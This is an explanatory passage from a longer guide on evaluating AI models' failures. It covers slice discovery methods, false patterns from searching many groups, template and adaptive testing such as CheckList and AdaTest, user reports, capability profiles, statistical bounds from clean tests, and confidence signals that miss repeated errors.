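*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups questions without labels, using only which models pass and fail them. If the same models fail two questions, the questions probably require a similar skill. With 2,664 tasks and 18 models, this approach predicted failures across models with an AUROC of 0.88. However, it requires results from many models, and someone still has to work out what the questions in a group have in common.

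### Clustering by meaning

When questions lack good labels, a program can group them by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or picture, and items with similar meanings have similar lists. Ordinary clustering puts similar items together whether or not the model got them right. A cluster about pensions might therefore mix a few hard questions with many easy ones and have an unremarkable error rate.

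Two methods from 2022 dealt with this by taking the model's mistakes into account. Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues, searches for crowded regions of the embedding space where the model does badly. *Domino* (2022), by Eyuboglu and colleagues, groups items that are similar in meaning and on which the model made similar mistakes. Because its embeddings represent pictures and text in the same space, it can also describe each group in words. As *CASPER* (2026) explains, Domino compares the group's embedding with those of many candidate phrases and picks the closest.

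The closest phrase describes what the pictures look like, which may not be why the model failed. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to get closer to the cause in *CB-SLICE*. Their method works on image classifiers that first predict a list of labelled features, called concepts, and then use them to choose an answer. In one test, the model has to add two handwritten digits, each from 0 to 3. The concepts include which digit is on the left and which is on the right.

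CB-SLICE starts with the pictures the model got wrong. It switches each concept in turn, from present to absent or the reverse, and measures how much the model's answer changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect and groups the pictures by the model's scores for those concepts. The grouping favours pictures that share both the true concepts and the model's mistakes about them. CB-SLICE then switches the concepts again to find which ones affect whether a picture belongs to its group, and uses those to describe the group.

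In the digit test, one group consisted of pictures in which the model had misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so it answered 5 instead of 6. A developer can see from this that the model has trouble reading the digit, not adding. In other groups, the model got all the important concepts right and still gave a wrong answer, typically because that combination of concepts had been rare in its training data. The developer can fix this by adding more examples of the combination.

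Konforti and colleagues compared methods on four sets of images with known weak groups. For each known group, they took the discovered group that matched it best and counted how many of its ten most typical images belonged to the known group. When they trained both stages of the classifier together, the average was between 83% and 100% for CB-SLICE, depending on the images, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino and no more than 13% for Spotlight. But this score is based only on the best match for each known group, so a method could also report several meaningless groups without lowering its score. CB-SLICE also needs a model built around labelled concepts, so it can't be used on ordinary chatbots.

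In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) looked for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. They took about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and other sources, and represented each word by an embedding of its context plus the probability that each model gave it. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each word using a few features out of 3,000. For each feature, they collected the words that fit it best and kept the feature only if the two models' probabilities for those words clearly differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote descriptions of the remaining features, and the researchers corrected or discarded the bad ones.

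BehaviorBox found differences between models that an overall score would not show. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was worse than the original at predicting text overall, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them, including common conversational phrases. These findings are more useful to developers than to users, because a model can predict the next word well and still give a wrong answer, and one model may beat another on a kind of text that both handle badly.

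### Asking a language model for the pattern

An evaluator can also give a language model the failed questions and ask what they have in common. Stringham and colleagues compared this approach with clustering. In their "Direct" method, they gave GPT-4o all the questions the tested model had got wrong and asked for short descriptions of the kinds of question that model was likely to fail. They told GPT-4o to avoid vague words such as "complex". Another method, D5, also included questions the tested model had got right, to find what set the failures apart.

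IntegrAI, which Mozannar and colleagues introduced in 2023, clusters the questions first. A language model then drafts a description of each cluster and refines it by looking at similar questions outside the cluster. A fourth method, Mapper Graphs, builds a network of overlapping clusters and merges neighbours when merging raises the product of their coverage and error ratio.

The researchers knew which labelled groups had an error ratio above 0.5, so they could check whether each method found them. Another language model, o3-mini, rated how closely each description matched each known group, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. For example, "requires addition of fractions" scored 3 for a group covering all four operations with fractions. Each known group received the score of its best-matching description, and the average of those scores was the method's recall. When a person also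 rated the Direct descriptions, the two sets of scores differed by only 0.051 on average.

| Test and model | Known groups | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
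| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| MMLU mathematics, GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| MMLU health, GPT-3.5-turbo | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct prompting beat IntegrAI in five of the seven comparisons, tied in one and lost narrowly in the other. IntegrAI's best score was 3.25, which it reached when the researchers also gave it the tested model's written reasoning. Extra reasoning didn't help consistently, and in some cases it made the descriptions worse because they focused on how many steps a problem took instead of what it was about.

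Stringham and colleagues, who also tested whether people can learn such patterns, found that a description scoring 4 was usually detailed enough to be useful. Descriptions scoring 3 often left out something important and were sometimes misleading. Direct prompting, the best of the simple methods, averages 4 or more in only one row of the table, so its descriptions often weren't good enough to teach.

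D5 did worse than Direct prompting in six of the seven rows, which is odd. Seeing the successes should help, since a feature that every question shares can't explain why the model fails on only some of them. The researchers don't know why prompting did better than clustering either. One possible reason is that the known groups were school subjects and skills, which a language model can easily name. A clustering method that found a real weakness that spanned several subjects would have gotten no credit for it.

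The recall score also doesn't show how many of a method's other descriptions are false, and language models produce many false ones. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested methods that use language models to propose patterns in another model's behaviour, and found that between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. The patterns covered all kinds of behaviour, such as how often an image generator draws orange cats, so the share may differ for errors. Language models may be good at suggesting patterns but poor at judging which ones are real, which would fit both this result and the recall score.

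### Why a search finds false patterns

Any search through enough groups will turn up some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model gets 100 of an evaluator's 1,000 test questions wrong, and she sorts the questions into 200 overlapping groups of 20 in ways unrelated to the errors. A group will contain two errors on average, but about 4% of the groups will contain five or more by chance. Around eight of the 200 will therefore have an error rate at least two and a half times that of the whole test. She will notice those eight, and she can probably think of a plausible description for each.

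The number of possible groups grows quickly when an evaluator combines labels. Ten yes-or-no labels define 20 groups when used one at a time, 180 in pairs and 960 in threes. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced an early method called Slice Finder, warned that even a small data set can yield an overwhelming number of groups on which the model seems to do badly, many of them due to chance.

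A quick first check is to calculate the chance that a random group of the same size would contain at least as many errors. *FreaAI* (2021) uses this calculation to discard weak candidates. For the 60 foreign-pension questions with 30 errors, the chance is far below one in a billion. For a group of 20 with five errors, it is about 4%, which is weak evidence after a search through 200 groups.

Fresh questions are a better test because they played no part in choosing the group. If the evaluator tests each of her eight false patterns on 20 new questions, each again has only about a 4% chance of producing five or more errors. On average, fewer than one of the eight will reach five errors. A real blind spot with a 50% error rate would reach five more than 99% of the time. But a group with a true error rate of 20%, twice the overall rate, would fall short about 63% of the time. To confirm a weakness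 of that size, she needs many more than 20 questions.

The fresh questions can come from the original test if she sets them aside before looking for patterns. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) did this in *Measurement Under Selection*, an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5. They asked the model to find codes in documents with several linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. Some questions required one lookup to get from a project to its code, while others required three. The researchers had included the three-lookup questions to see whether their method would detect the difficulty.

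The JANUS method shuffles the labels to estimate how large a difference in error rates can arise by chance. If half of the questions have the label "long chain", for example, it reassigns the label to a random half and recalculates the difference. It repeats this for many labels and looks further only at differences with the original labels that stand out from those with shuffled labels. A pattern then has to show a difference of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, in the questions set aside.

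The model got 65.0% of the long-chain questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. The difference was 67 percentage points in the half used for the search and 48 points in the half set aside. Some shrinkage is normal, because a search tends to pick groups on which the model happened to do especially badly. An evaluator should therefore tell users the error rate from the half set aside. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five of them involved long chains, so they were versions of one weakness.

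Setting questions aside doesn't remove every false pattern. To measure this, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained and ran JANUS 50,000 times. With the settings they had used for LongBench v2, a public test of questions about documents, at least one false pattern passed the first stage in 23.0% of runs. In 8.5% of runs, one also passed the check on the questions set aside. A standard statistical correction, which requires stronger evidence when more patterns are tested, reduced these figures to 4.6% and 1.4%.

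The same small tests miss many real weaknesses. In simulations, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. It reached a confirmation rate of about 80% only when the difference was about 36 to 47 points, depending on the test. JANUS confirmed no blind spots in the samples Repantis and colleagues took from two public tests, but the model may still have had some there.

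Madras and colleagues found a similar tradeoff. They let a language model use half of its questions to look for patterns and the other half to test them. This lowered the share of false patterns to roughly their target of 10%, but the model also found 36% fewer true patterns on average with the same number of questions. Their own method, DISCO, finds more true patterns under the same limit, partly because it sets the standard of evidence by the number of patterns it actually tested, which other methods have to guess in advance.

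An evaluator might accept more false patterns to find more real ones if a false warning does little harm, but she should use more of her budget to check patterns if a false warning would make people reject a useful tool.

### Checking the description

Even when a group is real, its description can be wrong. Suppose a clustering program finds the 60 questions about foreign pensions, but the evaluator describes them as "questions about pensions". If 300 questions in the test fit that description and the model got 36 of them wrong, the error ratio is 36/264, or 0.14, barely higher than for the whole test. Users who followed a warning based on that description would lose 264 correct answers to avoid 36 errors.

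For *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson and colleagues showed discovered groups of images to 15 people. A description could fit most of the images in a group even though the model didn't do badly on the full set of images that fit it. People also explained the same group in different ways. For this reason, *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) recommends collecting every example that matches a description before trusting it. The new test questions should match the description as users will read it, whether or not they resemble the original cluster.

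*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds another check for systems that detect objects in images. An AI model rates how well each object fits a description such as "bicycle lying on the ground". The researchers keep the description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. If the description names the real source of difficulty, the system should make the most errors on the objects that fit it best.

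People can take a long time to decide which examples fit a description. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) try to reduce that work. They give the example of asking GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north. It wrongly answered Montreal, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. A program could then suggest a similar question that GPT-5 also got wrong, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris is going north or south, and ask a person whether the two mistakes belong to the same group.

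The program learns from each reply and usually selects the example it classifies with the least confidence to be labelled next. The researchers tested this on online comments, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B. For a category called "disagree", a program trained on 250 of a possible 12,504 labels (2%) classified 85.8% of comments correctly. A few hundred labels were enough for comments that mentioned women or Christians, which tend to share obvious words, but for some categories based on readers' reactions, accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000.

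The reduction in labels is less certain than the percentage makes it seem. The version that used the fewest labels needed careful tuning, and a simpler one needed 1,000 labels to reach 83.0%. Accuracy can also overstate how well a program performs when a category is rare, since the program can score well by always answering "no". And because people had defined the categories in advance, the experiment tested how few labels a program needs to find more members of a known group, not whether it can discover an unknown group.

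### Weaknesses missing from the test

None of these methods can find a weakness that the test questions don't cover. If every question in a test states the ISA allowance correctly, no way of grouping the answers will reveal that the model accepts a false figure, as happened in the Which? test. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and so does *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), whose findings depend on the prompts used. That paper controls the rate of false discoveries, which can show that a pattern is real but not that every pattern has been found.

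Weaknesses that barely appear in the test are hard to find. If only two of 1,000 questions concern a particular tax relief, the model has about a 1% chance of getting both wrong by luck. In a search through several hundred topics with two questions each, that would happen several times.

Coverage also depends on how common each kind of question is in the test. In the example, questions about foreign pensions made up 6% of the test and 30% of the errors. If they made up 30% of what users ask, and the error rates stayed the same, they would account for about 74% of the errors users meet. The error ratio would still be 1.0. An evaluator who has records of real use can correct for this by reweighting her results, but if the test has no questions of a certain kind, she has to write new ones.

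## Finding failures that the test data do not contain

An unknown unknown is a confident error of a kind that nobody thought to test. Nobody has a reason to check for it, as they would if the chatbot had marked its answer as doubtful or an evaluator already knew that the chatbot does badly on questions about foreign pensions. Slice discovery can't find an unknown unknown if the test data contain no questions of that kind.

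A test that seems to cover a subject can miss a weakness within it. In *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied a version of BERT that judged whether a sentence was positive or negative. On a standard test built from film reviews, it correctly judged 91.5% of the sentences that contained a negation. The researchers then wrote sentences with neutral words between the negation and the praise, such as "I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff". BERT got 74.0% of those wrong. Test questions often come from the same source as the training data, so a kind of sentence that is rare in one is usually rare in the other.

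An evaluator needs new cases to find failures that the test data do not contain. She can write them from templates, have a language model suggest them, ask professionals to try the tool on their own work, or collect reports from users.

### Writing tests from templates

CheckList, the method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced, starts with a list of abilities that a task requires, such as understanding negation or coping with typos. For each ability, the tester tries to write three types of test:

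- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a person's name.
- A directional test makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline, the model shouldn't rate the tweet as more positive.

Invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled real messages, because the tester only compares the model's answers before and after changing a message. When the researchers added negative phrases to airline tweets, Google's commercial model rated 34.6% of the tweets as noticeably more positive.

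Testers can use a template instead of writing every case by hand. A template with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a thing produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the service". Ten choices for each gap would give 1,000 sentences. Google's model failed 76.4% of the cases from this template. An evaluator could look for the ISA mistake in the same way, with a template that states the correct allowance in some questions and a false one in others.

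To see whether the method helps, the researchers gave 18 people with some experience of language models two hours to test BERT on a different task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked unaided, six received the list of abilities, and six received the list and the templates.

| Average per person | Unaided | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
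| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. Nobody in the unaided group tested negation or the order of events, although BERT was weak on both. The templates added many more test cases but exposed few extra faults, and with six people per group, the difference in faults could be chance. Participants judged for themselves how serious each fault was, but someone who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

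CheckList also helped a Microsoft team that had already tested its commercial sentiment model extensively. In about five hours with the method, the team found many faults it hadn't known about.

A person has to think of each template, which then varies only the words in its gaps. The three commercial models in the study passed simple fairness tests with sentences such as "I am a black woman". Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues warned that this showed only that the models weren't unfair enough to fail those tests, not that they were fair.

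### Searching near each failure

Two years later, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, had a language model suggest variations on such sentences. After one round, they found that Microsoft's model rated "I am a racial minority" as negative.

The tool AdaTest starts with a few example sentences on one topic. It puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, which writes between 25 and 150 similar ones. AdaTest runs these through the model under test and shows the tester the few that the model most likely got wrong. The tester keeps the valid ones, and AdaTest uses them in its next prompt. It puts the worst failures near the end, where they influence GPT-3 most.

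The search moves towards failures step by step. One tester began with "This is not good", which the model correctly rated 0% likely to be positive. Over several rounds, she reached "I didn't think the pizza was any good", which it rated 28% likely to be positive, and then "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it wrongly rated 94% likely. Small differences in wording can change the result. The model correctly rated "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral.

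Ten experts tried AdaTest and CheckList on the same models and topics, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, including many in topics where the original CheckList tests had found almost none. Twenty-four people with no technical background also found about ten times as many failures with AdaTest as with a simpler tool that only showed the model's verdict as they typed. They always used the simpler tool first, so part of the gain may come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave AdaTest four times as productive.

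A person still has to choose where the search begins. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, point out that AdaTest relies on its user for the first tests and topics and is likely to suggest cases that lack variety. Their version, AdaTest++, lets testers ask for cases in plain words. Six researchers with more than seven years' experience of studying harm from algorithms tried an early version. They used their knowledge of existing weaknesses to request cases such as sarcastic film reviews. This kind of knowledge speeds up the search, but it also leads testers to look where they already expect failures.

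An adaptive search also can't show how common a failure is. An evaluator may find 60 failures in an hour, but the program selected those cases because the model was likely to fail them. To estimate a failure rate, she needs a random sample of the questions people ask.

### Trials by professionals on their own work

Professionals know which questions come up in their work and what a good answer must contain, and outsiders find this hard to imitate. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's experiment, non-experts tried to write acceptable political statements that a moderation model would wrongly mark as toxic, some for their own side and some for the other. Other people who held the view expressed in each statement then judged whether they could see themselves posting it. They accepted statements about twice as often when the writer shared their politics. An evaluator who guesses what a pension adviser would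 ask may have the same difficulty.

In a trial of a pension tool, ten advisers might each enter 30 recent cases. Real cases contain complications that a test writer might not invent, such as a client who has moved abroad twice or remembers an old allowance. Each adviser should write down what the answer must include before reading the tool's reply. Otherwise she may accept a wrong answer from the tool, as many of Shaw and Nave's participants did, or overlook a missing step, as Colombatto and colleagues' participants did.

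Such trials are expensive, so they tend to be small and to miss rare failures. If a tool fails once in every 1,000 cases, a trial of 300 cases has a 74% chance of including no failures. Advisers also word their questions more precisely than most savers do, so a trial with advisers is weak evidence of how well the same tool would serve the public. Advisers may also miss errors outside their specialism.

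### Reports from real use

Reports from ordinary users cover far more situations than a trial can. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 college students to report on their use of ChatGPT for two weeks. For each report, the students used a short browser form to describe what they had wanted to do and how it had gone, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and link to the whole conversation. They sent in 206 reports, and the researchers could still open the transcripts for 194 of them.

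The researchers found a failure in 45 of these conversations, or about 23%. In 15 of them, ChatGPT answered a different question from the one the student meant. In ten, repeated attempts never led to a usable result, and seven contained factual errors. In one, ChatGPT refused the request, and another lacked adequate sources. In the other 11, the student was clearly dissatisfied, but neither the note nor the transcript showed why.

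Satisfaction ratings alone would have hidden many of these problems. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, and even the failed conversations averaged 3.02. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation a 4, but noted that ChatGPT "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". According to Ojewale and colleagues, nothing in that transcript suggested a failure. Students' notes are also often too vague on their own. When a student writes that the model "talked in circles", a developer has to read the conversation to find out what went wrong.

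Ojewale and colleagues conclude that most of the failures could be recognised only by reading the transcript and the user's note together. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They read each student's note before the transcript, and they counted a conversation as a failure only if the note or the rating indicated one. A better test would be to give other readers only the transcripts and see how many of the 45 failures they found.

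Students chose which conversations to report, so the 23% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails them. The researchers suggest also collecting a random sample. The number of reports also depends partly on a model's popularity and release date, according to *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), which draws on 5,302 public reports about open-source models. A tool with few complaints may therefore just have few users.

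Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% of those that ended after one exchange. An evaluator with thousands of transcripts and no notes could therefore start with the longer ones, but she would miss the failures in single exchanges, about nine of the 45.

User reports are least likely to reveal the errors that matter most here, because people don't report wrong answers they believe. A saver who accepts a false ISA limit may give the conversation a 5. The seven factual errors in the student reports are therefore probably an undercount, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge.

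A language model can also look for failures in conversations that nobody complained about. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) used GPT-5.4-nano to label failures such as ignored instructions, which a keyword search can't find because no particular word marks them. A model can often detect these by comparing the answer with the request, but to recognise a false tax limit, it would also need to know the right one.

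### Predicting success from a task's demands

No evaluator can test every task in advance, but she may be able to predict how a model will do on a new task from what it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called ADeLe, which rates each task's demands on 18 scales from 0 (none) to 5 or more (very high). Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge.

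Another scale measures how unusual a task is, since a model may have memorised the answer to a common one. The last scale, volume, measures how much a task includes. Tasks that include more are harder to pass under all-or-nothing marking like Saturn's.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests on 18 scales of demand, and gave the questions to 15 models. For each scale, they plotted how a model's success rate fell as the demand rose. The model's ability on that scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities form the model's capability profile.

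A simplified example from the paper has four scales. The model's ability levels are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2, an explanation you couldn't get from an ordinary test score.

For more precise predictions, the researchers trained a statistical program for each model to estimate its chance of success from a question's ratings. On unseen questions from the same collection, the programs' AUROC was 0.84 on average and 0.88 for GPT-4o, and their estimates were well calibrated. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions' text did about as well on AUROC, but training it took 300 hours for each model tested, compared with four seconds for the statistical program. Zhou and colleagues report that the ratings had a clearer advantage on new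 kinds of task and on new tests, which is the advantage an evaluator needs when she has no data for a task.

The research appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), it also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason: they used tests that demanded very different levels of the same abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's ratings to estimate the risk of failure before a model produces an answer.

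The strongest models in the 2025 version were GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, so the profiles themselves are out of date. Some abilities also had thin coverage, with only about 300 questions that required an understanding of other people's thoughts or feelings. GPT-4o's ratings generally agreed with those of five human raters, but it may rate a question as easy because it has missed something misleading in it. If GPT-4o doesn't notice that a question gives the wrong ISA allowance, the program may predict success on the kind of question that models tend to get wrong.

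### Long tasks and reliability

An ability level in ADeLe marks the point at which a model fails half the time. The best-known measure of AI performance on long tasks, the 50% time horizon, uses the same threshold. It was developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and is the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. An 80% time horizon is the length of task the model completes four times in five.

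Mineault and colleagues report a 50% horizon of 16 hours for Mythos, a 2026 model from Anthropic. They also found that for leading models from GPT-4 to Mythos, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which would be a little over three hours for Mythos. Both figures are rough, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A company that gave Mythos 100 such tasks of 16 hours each should expect about 50 failures. With three-hour tasks, it should still expect about 20, which is far too many for most work that nobody checks.

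A company that wanted 99% reliability would have to choose much shorter tasks. If a model were equally likely to fail at every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. Mythos's estimated 80% horizon is shorter than five hours, so its 99% horizon may well be shorter than 14 minutes.

From GPT-4 to Mythos, the 50% horizon grew from four minutes to 16 hours, while its ratio to the 80% horizon barely changed. Newer models are therefore more reliable on a task of a given length. But people who give them longer tasks in response may see failures as often as before.

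### What a clean test proves

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 new questions at random from real use, and the model answers all of them correctly. If the model has a chance *p* of failing each question, and the questions are independent, then:

chance of no failures in 300 trials = (1 − p)^300

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a model that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. Statisticians call this 1% the upper 95% confidence bound.

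At a failure rate of 1%, 10,000 uses would include about 100 failures. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but a test of 300 questions with no failures can't rule out 100.

| Clean independent trials | Upper 95% bound on failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

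For tests of about 30 questions or more, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound. To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000 uses, the evaluator would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is more than most teams could mark by hand. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Repeated or very similar questions don't count as independent trials. If 300 sentences come from one CheckList template, the model may pass them all for the same reason, so they may provide little more evidence than one trial. Likewise, five correct replies to the same question, as in Saturn's test, are weak evidence of how the model would answer a different one.

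The calculation also assumes that the marker recognises every failure. If she overlooks missing deadlines, a clean result says nothing about missing deadlines.

### When the bound no longer applies

The bound holds only for the mix of questions in the test. Suppose a model fails on 10% of questions that combine several tax rules and on no others. If only three of the 300 test questions combine rules, the model has about a 73% chance of answering all 300 correctly. If 30% of customers' questions combine rules, it will fail on 3% of all customers' questions, or 300 in 10,000, which is three times the bound.

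This can happen even if nobody changes the tool. Customers may start asking about a new tax rule, or the firm may offer the tool to people with more complicated finances. The evaluator can compare recent questions with those in the test and draw a new sample if the mix has changed.

A new version of the model needs a new test, because even a correction can cause new failures. Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a model related to BERT that had rated neutral statements about immigration as negative. The corrected model often rated strong opinions about immigration, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", as neutral.

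Something similar happened at a software company whose model looked for tasks in emails and meeting notes. The model had missed sentences such as "the experiment will be run next week". After the team corrected this, the model began to label "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task. In both cases, another round of testing exposed the new fault, and more training removed it.

An update may also make little difference. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues tested the three commercial models in November 2019 and again in April 2020. The results were similar, but nobody could have been sure of that without retesting.

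The evaluator should keep her old tests, because they quickly show whether a known failure has returned. Software engineers call this regression testing. *AdaT²* (2026) examines how well it works for conversational agents in airline and retail tasks by planting faults in the agents' policies and counting how many the saved tests detect.

Old tests can miss new weaknesses, though. Ribeiro and Lundberg built a set of tests for Microsoft's model and then ran them on Google's. Most topics revealed failures immediately, but immigration revealed none. After one round of new test suggestions, they found that Google's model rated "I am an immigrant myself" as negative. A retest should therefore include a new search for failures as well as the saved tests. To claim the 1% bound for the new version, the evaluator also needs another 300 trials without a failure, on questions drawn from current use.

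## What the model's own confidence can and cannot reveal

Testing can show which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, but not whether a particular answer given to a saver is wrong. The model's confidence might help with that. If it were low whenever the answer was wrong, a designer could flag or withhold those answers, even on kinds of question nobody had thought to test. For this purpose, how well the confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones (its discrimination) matters more than how closely it matches the model's actual accuracy (its calibration).

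### Three ways to obtain a confidence signal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If someone asks for the ISA allowance and the model gives "20,000" a probability of 0.95, a developer can treat 0.95 as the model's confidence in that answer. For a longer answer, she can average the token probabilities or take the lowest.

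The probabilities a model assigns to its words take almost no extra computation to collect, since the model calculates them anyway. But *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies selling access to leading models often don't release them. The probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording, not just about the fact. A model might split its probability between "£20,000" and "20 thousand pounds", which would make it look less certain of the amount than it is.

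The developer can instead ask the model to state how likely its answer is to be right, from 0 to 100. This takes one more line in the prompt and works with any model. However, the model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and the number can change with the wording of the request.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with their token probabilities. For each measure, it groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The average gap was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. The comparison gives token probabilities an advantage, because the researchers had already adjusted them to match the model's accuracy. Stated confidence still helped predict when a model would decline to answer after the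 researchers accounted for token probabilities.

The third option is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how often the answers agree. If nine of ten replies give £20,000, agreement is 90%. The developer doesn't need access to the model's internal numbers, but ten replies cost about ten times as much as one. She also needs a program to judge whether replies with different wording mean the same thing.

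### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is useful only if the model guesses differently each time it lacks the right answer, but it often repeats the same wrong one. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random replies all mean the same as the model's default answer. It tests error-detection methods on trivia and science questions, using four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One method is a probe, a small program that learns to predict errors from a model's internal activity.

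| Signal | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on errors the model repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's rating of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Agreement among replies | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe that also uses a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Agreement was one of the best signals for errors that varied and the worst for errors that the model repeated. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a repeated error has complete agreement and no correct answer can have more. But the other signals also did worse on repeated errors, which the definition doesn't explain. Repeated errors seem to look more like correct answers inside the model too.

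Larger models gave fewer wrong answers that varied between attempts, but they repeated the same wrong answer about as often as smaller models, or slightly more often. As models grow, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that can't be detected by checking whether a model's answers agree.

A second model can help because different models often repeat different mistakes. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B repeated. But the developer needs to run two models, access the internals of both, and collect answers marked right or wrong to train the probes.

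*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also reports this problem, with over 68% of one class of errors persisting through ten further attempts. Among answers the models rated at least 95% likely to be correct, agreement was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering may repeat their errors more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Each version answered every question eight times. If *n* of those answers are wrong and *n_a* of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the chance that two wrong answers match is:

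C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / n(n − 1)

If a model gives four wrong answers, three of them "12" and one "15", then C is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5. Reasoning raised the smaller model's average from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of 500 maths problems. It also raised the average in the other nine comparisons, which covered both sizes and five tests.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate. On average, the share of questions that a model got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. Users of a reasoning model may therefore see fewer errors, but agreement is probably a worse guide to the errors that remain.

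In the smaller model, higher token probabilities went with right answers when reasoning was off but with wrong answers when it was on. A developer who sets a confidence threshold in one mode has to test it again before using it in the other.

### The cost of withholding doubtful answers

Selective answering lets a model answer only when its confidence passes a threshold. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, May 2026) estimates that a typical model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

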